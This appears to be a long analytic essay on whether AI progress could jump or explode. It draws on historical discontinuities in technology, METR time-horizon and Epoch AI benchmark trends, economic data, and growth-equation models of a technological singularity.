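Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest of these jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, which is eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, these would have taken over 5,000 years by this rough calculation. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years, or over 3,000 with other reasonable choices of trend.

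The same page finds no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An extra atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of building the factories is spread over the nine bombs made by then. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the bomb casing and everything else a finished weapon needs.

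This is the best historical support for the idea that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most. But the smoothness did not last long. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than conventional firebombing for the same number of deaths. A comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that anyone can make a jump disappear by choosing a suitable measure and period, and that what mattered about the bomb was that physics allowed it at all. That seems right about the bomb's consequences, since a government in 1945 would have learned very little about them from a chart of explosive power per dollar.

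The atomic bomb supports Yudkowsky's comparison with critical mass less than it might seem to. AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. Timing also mattered. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before their use, and that once governments took the possibility seriously, it seemed worth a significant share of national income. So the jump came from an unfamiliar source of energy, and a bomb that used it was already worth building by the time people discovered it was possible. Unlike simply training a larger network, discovering a new learning method could be similar.

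### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

For about eighty years, passenger liners raised the transatlantic speed record in small steps. Then in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that their flight advanced the speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic by 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

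The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped when aircraft could first fly far enough to make the trip, though no feature of aircraft had suddenly improved by that much. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the record liner of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its range was only a few hundred feet, so its speed didn't count toward the record. Aircraft speed and range both improved over the next sixteen years, and when the range reached about 1,600 miles, all the gains in speed entered the record at once.

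The flight closely matches the argument about the last part of a job. In AI, reliability over long tasks might play the role that range played for aircraft. A model could become faster and cheaper for years while making too many mistakes to finish a month-long project alone, and then start finishing such projects at a speed no person could match. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile and adds that people could have predicted that jump by tracking rocket speeds and aircraft speeds separately. So this kind of jump should be predictable if somebody measures the limiting skill.

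### How low the base rate is

AI Impacts concluded that the base rate of large jumps was "extremely low" and that no argument gave strong reason to expect a higher rate for AI. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps. After the full study, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a robust jump of at least a hundred years' progress, or about 2 percent over twenty years. But about 14 percent of all the progress in these trends came in such jumps. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to whether AI will cross a particular level of ability in one jump, because a jump makes a lot of progress in very little time. That chance would be about one in seven, which is low but not negligible.

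Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts calls the results a loose upper bound, but it also warns that some trends cover short periods, so the study may have missed jumps in them. A random sample of technologies would avoid the selection bias, but defining one is difficult, and few technologies have good data.

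The choice of measure matters just as much. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Grace reports that these averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. A score on a single AI test is more like the size of a ship, and the total value of AI's work is more like a measure of an industry, so we should expect many more jumps in test scores than in economic output.

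The size of a jump can depend even more on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. In 1858, the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship size had been growing exponentially, the ship was about 400 years early. But the largest British warships had been growing along a faster-than-exponential curve that headed for infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. After that, by many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years, and the *Great Eastern* lost money.

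The study also found that jumps tend to come with faster progress afterwards. Fifteen of the trends changed their rate of progress sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductivity by about 140 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the rate of progress rose from 0.4 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

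### Whether AI belongs with ships and explosives

The study covers only two AI trends, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, reduced errors in image recognition by no more than a few years' worth of earlier progress, but the study had only two years of earlier results for comparison. It does not cover AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky would presumably cite first as examples of a jump.

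The AI Impacts method also excludes measures that start from zero, since any first step from zero would be infinitely large. This makes it a poor guide to the theorems AI proved in 2026. Shortly before then, AI had proved almost no famous conjectures, so there was no earlier trend to break, yet mathematicians saw their field change within months. AI Impacts argues that an important new ability should also show up in some broader, older measure, such as profit. It might eventually, but a field can be transformed before any such measure moves, as mathematics was.

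People on both sides choose comparisons that suit them, which Astral Codex Ten calls "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky picks nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and apes, and Christiano picks ships, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution. The best reason to treat AI as a special case is that AI systems, unlike ships, may help design their successors. All of the 38 trends depended on human researchers, whose brains stayed much the same throughout. This difference could affect whether progress speeds up, which the historical study can't show, but it gives no particular reason to expect a single leap.

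### Walsh's and Thorstad's doubts

Walsh and Thorstad argue more against the intelligence explosion than against a single jump. In 2016, Walsh expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but did not expect runaway growth afterwards. One of his objections is that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

That is a good objection to arguments based only on faster chips, but it doesn't apply to a machine that can already do the work. Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's thought experiment about minds that run a million times as fast as ours and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still took a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. They would probably spend most of their time waiting for experiments and factories, so research wouldn't go a million times faster, but it could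 go much faster.

Walsh also sees nothing special about human intelligence, which he places on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. He is right about intelligence, but human level matters economically because research can currently go only as fast as people can do it. Another objection is that some problems get harder faster than any computer improves. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling the computing power only lets us raise n by one. But as Walsh acknowledges, such results are mostly about worst cases, and AI generally relies on approximate methods. AI researchers can make progress with a better way to train networks even if it isn't the best possible one.

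Thorstad argues that a claim as unusual as the singularity hypothesis needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little. Chalmers, for example, compares Alan Turing with an average person to support the claim that smarter designers make proportionately smarter machines. Thorstad points out that Turing is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

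Good ideas tend to get harder to find. Thorstad notes that the United States approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But over the same period, that number grew about three-million-fold. If chips could have done the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. Whether the same holds for AI research has to be measured, and the history of chips doesn't settle it in Thorstad's favour.

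Thorstad would answer that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially more computing has produced roughly linear gains. But whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. The standard chess rating, Elo, is designed so that each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence would be linear on a logarithmic scale. And even if each copy of an AI system got no smarter, twice as many chips could run twice as many copies.

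Bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. Thorstad notes that a single step that can't be sped up limits the whole process. New chip factories take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are strong reasons to doubt that growth could continue through many orders of magnitude, as the singularity hypothesis requires, but much weaker reasons to doubt a few years of extraordinarily fast growth. Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about AI and the economy, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. If AI research went ten times faster for three years and then hit a bottleneck, he would still be right about the singularity, but those three years would have produced as much progress as thirty years at the old pace.

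## Measured trends in AI ability and in the economy

Neither of the AI trends in AI Impacts' study includes language models. Since then, several organisations have tested each new model in much the same way, so we can check more directly whether recent progress has departed from its earlier trend. The answer depends a good deal on what the testers measure and the scale they use.

### How METR measures a time horizon

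METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The model usually finishes several times faster.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's 50 percent time horizon. METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

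Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It then completes 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, 67 percent of one-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is half an hour.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often have been faster. The horizon is meant to measure how long a chain of connected work a model can manage, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

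### From seven months to about three

The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Progress has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 165 days on METR's original tasks and 131 days, a little over four months, on a larger set released in January 2026. Many of the same models were measured on both sets, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks.

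Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a doubling time of about four months. It lists horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. This 180-fold increase averages one doubling every 3.2 months, but growth slowed from one doubling every 2.7 months in the first year to one every four months in the second.

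The uneven pace may come from the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anthropic's models covered most of this easier range in the first year, so their horizon may have risen sharply without an equally large gain in ability.

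Errors in the human task times have little effect on the doubling time, which moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that equals only about five months of progress at the recent pace, and an error that affects all models equally would not change the pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

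The upper limit on measurement is more serious. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, reached "at least" 16 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would take another 14 months to reach a working month of about 170 hours, which is far above what METR could reliably measure.

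*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a long time horizon on tasks with automatic checks doesn't imply an equally long one for choosing what to research.

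### Epoch AI's index and FrontierMath

Any one test eventually becomes too easy, so the research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model uses one table of results to estimate how able each AI system is, how hard each test is, and how sharply each test's scores rise with ability. A good score on a hard test counts for more, and the index has no maximum. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

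Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen linearly since then, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure.

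The pace may since have increased again. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 a year later (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If five points still equal a doubling, that 20-point gain is four doublings in a year, or one every three months. A line that starts at the first reasoning model's score of 136.6 and rises 14 points a year would have reached only about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about seven points, or six months, ahead of it. But the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone is almost seven points wide, so one record isn't enough to establish a new trend.

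Progress looks far more dramatic on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

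A steady rise in ability could have produced this too. A score of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6 percent means odds of about 41 to 1. If the odds grew by the same percentage each month for 14 months, the score would take about three months to reach 20 percent, six more to reach 80 percent, and another five to reach 97.6. Most of the gain would come in the middle six months, even though the odds grew at a constant rate. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether the actual rise was this regular, and they come from slightly different versions of the test.

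Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on the index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra led by more in mathematics but trailed by three points in software engineering. So the model had nearly complete success on one famous test but only a small lead in general ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a candidate jump

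Because Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, but we can't tell from that number alone how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

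Seven months is about 6 percent of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Mythos doesn't stand out on METR's chart. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours about two months earlier, and a four-month doubling time would put the next model at roughly 16 hours. But METR could establish only that Mythos reached at least 16 hours, so this test would have missed a large jump.

No plausible advance could pass a test that requires ten years of progress in a single step on a measure that doubles every few months. Ten years of progress is a factor of about a million if the measure doubles every six months, a billion if it doubles every four, and a trillion if it doubles every three. At the three-month rate, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would have to be followed by one that could do tasks requiring more than eight billion years of human work.

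It makes more sense to compare a lead with the time people need to respond. On a measure that doubles every four months, a seven-month lead is a factor of 3.4. Losing those seven months matters a great deal to defenders who had expected to use them to fix their software. Anthropic writes that the bottleneck in defence has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them quickly enough.

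A faster pace can also move a measure further from its old trend than any single release does. If the horizon used to double every seven months but doubles every four months for two years, it ends up 18 months ahead of the old trend, even if no individual model produces a jump.

### Straight lines and explosions from the same record

The choice of scale affects whether progress is accelerating even more than it affects the size of a jump, as Elo ratings illustrate. Suppose a chess program starts 800 Elo points below the world champion and gains 100 a year. Every 400 Elo points changes the odds by a factor of ten. The program's expected score is the share of match points it would win in a long match against the champion.

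| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Odds against the champion | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | even | 50% |
| 12 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same program, but only the expected score barely changes at first, then rises sharply and levels off. Someone who looked only at match results would probably report a breakthrough around year eight.

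Likewise, METR's horizon grows exponentially when measured in hours, while Epoch AI's index shows much the same progress as a straight line. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That finding is about hours of human work and doesn't establish that intelligence grew exponentially. In a separate analysis of whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's horizon, so steady exponential growth counted as no acceleration. Ord notes that recent models of an intelligence explosion often track the efficiency of AI systems instead, which avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence.

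We can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by choosing a suitable scale, which removes any gradual acceleration. But if the slope suddenly doubles at one moment, it doubles on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after that moment by the same number.

Reasoning models may have caused such a break. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that growth in the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Important models are released months apart, so it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual acceleration.

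### Anthropic's faster pace

A second possible break appears in Anthropic's models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data and found that ability had grown about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. The published measure is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

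Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The visible data also fit more than one explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, separates the largest models from the smaller ones and gets a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because a jump adds a fixed amount once, while faster growth keeps increasing the lead over the earlier trend.

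Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argues in a recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that each company has sped up only once. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The frontier sped up twice because Anthropic overtook OpenAI and now sets it, not because the whole field doubled its pace twice.

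I think this is a good reason not to treat every steeper trend as the start of a feedback loop. If the pace of progress doubles once and then stays constant, each year brings two years of progress at the old pace. Compressing years of progress into months would require the pace to keep rising. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which is some evidence that the pace is still rising, but a year or so of further releases would be much more informative.

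### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The trends above come mostly from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR acknowledges that real jobs are messier and that its agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Epoch AI found the same gap with much newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

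*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of AI time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimate for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central internal figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

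Part of this gap could come from requests that no AI could have fulfilled, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15 percent of requests fail because the agent lacks access to a file or the question has no answer, it must complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed at 80 percent overall. If its odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, the impossible requests cut its 80 percent horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. As their share approaches 20 percent, the horizon falls towards zero.

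But a constant share of impossible requests would lower the horizon without changing how fast it doubles. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations had predicted. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given the AI harder work as it improved, but this is the best evidence so far that the benchmark trend overstates how quickly AI becomes useful for real research. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from recent trends that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which is too early if Naam is right.

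### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economic data avoid some of these problems, because customers decide what AI's work is worth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like as it approached runaway growth. The answer depends mostly on how easily computing can replace other inputs, including human labor.

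Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by using three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on it, and its share of the economy grows. If they use only one and a half times as much, they spend 25 percent less, and its share shrinks.

Computing's share of costs matters because an input contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its share. If the amount of computing grows by 40 percent a year and makes up 5 percent of all costs, it adds about two percentage points to annual growth. At 50 percent, it would add about twenty. If computing easily substitutes for other inputs, growth keeps speeding up as computing's share rises. If it substitutes poorly, computing becomes a trivial expense, and the economy grows only as fast as the things computers can't replace.

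Nordhaus tested for accelerating productivity, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, capital growing faster than output, and information equipment making up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests were negative on the data he had, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Productivity growth is still the clearest sign that a singularity is not under way. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, and at that rate output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

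Total output looks stronger. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the same quarter, and Axios attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to output before its chips are used, so this growth doesn't show that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive. One quarter is also too short to establish a trend. Even if growth stayed at 4.3 percent, it would be far below the roughly 19 percent a year that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

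Labour's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's theory predicts. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in that quarter, and the International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But high profits at a few companies could lower the share even if AI replaced no workers, and the figure leaves out what self-employed people earn. Without faster productivity growth, I would treat the fall as weak evidence.

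Investment gives the most support to the idea of a coming break. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are using more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Nordhaus's model requires this combination of rising spending and falling prices. However, investors are buying chips for customers they expect to have later, and AI investment will keep its share of the economy only if those customers arrive.

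### Why adoption could be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect those customers to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products across the economy. Even after a method exists, the later steps take time. A hospital has to find out how an AI system fails before it can rely on it, and an organisation often has to rearrange its work to benefit. Factories took about forty years to get the full gains from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor helped little until owners redesigned the building and the work inside it.

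Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from depending on it. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. That figure is now old, and Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, though how often people use AI doesn't measure how much of a job it does.

Models can therefore be very capable even when output is weak. Stewart also links to data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Claude Fable 5, even though models had become much better at exploiting software. Safeguards and faster patching may have helped, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. Either way, someone judging the models' ability by the number of incidents would have missed the improvement.

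The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on hospitals or factories adopting AI. A few companies own the models and the chips, and their staff can use a better model long before the public can. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". The remaining obstacles within these companies are poor judgement, unreliable work and the time experiments take. National productivity figures don't measure any of these. The 2.1 percent increase is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the US economy, but AI research could be going several times faster than before without changing that figure for years.

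## When a feedback loop produces a mathematical singularity

If AI research does speed up inside a few companies, later progress depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Growth models express that dependence as an equation. Small changes to the equation determine whether progress fades, keeps speeding up, or becomes infinite on a particular date.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

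Let A be some measure of the ability of AI software. In the simplest model of the loop, the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^m

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent m sets how strongly current ability affects the speed of further progress. If m = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially as A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is its starting value. If m is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so ability still rises, but its percentage growth rate falls.

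If m is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises. To see where this leads, turn the equation upside down. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/(kA^m), and adding up these times from A₀ all the way to infinity gives a finite total:

t* = 1/((m − 1)kA₀^(m−1))

Ability follows A₀/(1 − t/t*)^(1/(m−1)) until that date. The term kA₀^(m−1) is the starting growth rate, so the wait is 1/((m − 1)kA₀^(m−1)). If m is 1 or less, the times add up to infinity, so there is no such date.

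The table starts all three cases at A = 1 with k = 1 per year.

| Exponent m | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

After a year, the bottom two rows differ by only about 5 percent. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out that as m gets closer to 1, the singularity comes later but still happens. At m = 1.01, for example, it arrives in year 100.

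Economists have often avoided such equations because infinite knowledge is impossible. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an argument that only m = 1 is plausible. With m above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and with m below 1, it must have started from zero at some past date. Sandberg replies that a growth model doesn't have to hold for all time. Astronomers still use Newton's law of gravity, even though it gives an infinite force at zero distance.

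### Where the exponent comes from

Chan and colleagues start from a standard economic model of research, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is research effort. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress, but duplicated work would lower λ. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

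When people do the research, better software doesn't automatically create more researchers. Under full automation it does. If an improvement lets the same AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, and the right-hand side becomes A^(1−β) × A^λ multiplied by a constant. This is the basic equation with

m = 1 + λ − β

So m is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so m is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

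When A doubles, the automated workforce doubles too, but keeping A's percentage growth rate steady then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. If r is 2, the required effort rises by 41 percent, less than the workforce has grown, so growth speeds up. If r is ½, the required effort quadruples, more than the workforce has grown, so growth slows.

How quickly growth speeds up depends on β as well as r, because m − 1 equals β(r − 1). Suppose r is 1.5 and the starting growth rate is the one in the table. If β is 1, then m is 1.5 and the model reaches infinity in year 2. If β is 0.2, then m is 1.1 and it reaches infinity in year 10.

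The derivation assumes that machines do all of the research and that experiments never run short of chips or data. It also treats progress as growth in the number of equally able researchers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. Chan and colleagues also consider that case, but they have to assume that gains in ability are equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable.

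A loop of this kind may have driven the world population growth that von Foerster fitted his curve to. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg restates, larger populations have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so m = 2. The curve stopped fitting after 1970. One explanation Sandberg reports is that parents had fewer children and invested more in each, so better technology no longer led to more people.

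In AI research, the equivalent link is the assumption that E grows in proportion to A. It would fail if companies moved a growing share of their automated workforce to other jobs, such as serving customers or checking safety. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates that, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, exponential growth would replace the singularity if the share doing other work rose to 47 percent by the time A had grown tenfold and 85 percent by the time it had grown a thousandfold. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity.

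### Solomonoff's accelerating computers

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff applied this reasoning to computer hardware in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, machines take over the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total is four years, as in the Yudkowsky series that Chalmers quotes.

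After n doublings, speed is 2^n times its starting value and the time left is 4/2^n years. Speed at time t is therefore 4/(4 − t), which is the basic equation with m = 2 and k = ¼. After twenty doublings, computers are a million times as fast and about two minutes remain. The next doubling would have to take one minute, including the time to make the new chips.

The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, the machines' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years.

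Solomonoff's own model includes a fixed yearly budget for buying machines. The cost of computing halves every four years when only the existing community of computer scientists works on it, and faster as machines join them. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to that whole community, the workforce becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. A hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets much cheaper in the meantime. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within about 11 years was very likely.

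### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of A. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), the time to reach infinity is the integral of dA/f(A), so there is a singularity only if that integral is finite.

If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A grows faster than any exponential. But log A grows only exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, A reaches 100 after one year, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion. These numbers soon lose any practical meaning, but A remains finite at every date.

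Such an equation could arise if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each researcher's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to log A, as they learn from one another. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to a power above 1. Kurzweil did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, but found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

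A very small difference in the growth equation can determine whether there is a singularity. Moravec found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) produces no singularity, but dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² does. No realistic measurement of AI progress could distinguish between the two. A rising growth rate isn't enough to identify a singularity. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on. It would grow about 310-fold in the first year and about 81-million-fold in two years, but would still be finite at every date.

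### The time for one pass round the loop

The equations so far assume that every tiny gain in A speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to build, train and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one pass round this loop the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, ability stays finite at every date, because only finitely many passes can happen by then and each adds a finite amount.

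The doubling time of A can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. This happens if the gains are tenfold, then a hundredfold, then ten-thousandfold, and so on, but every generation still takes a year.

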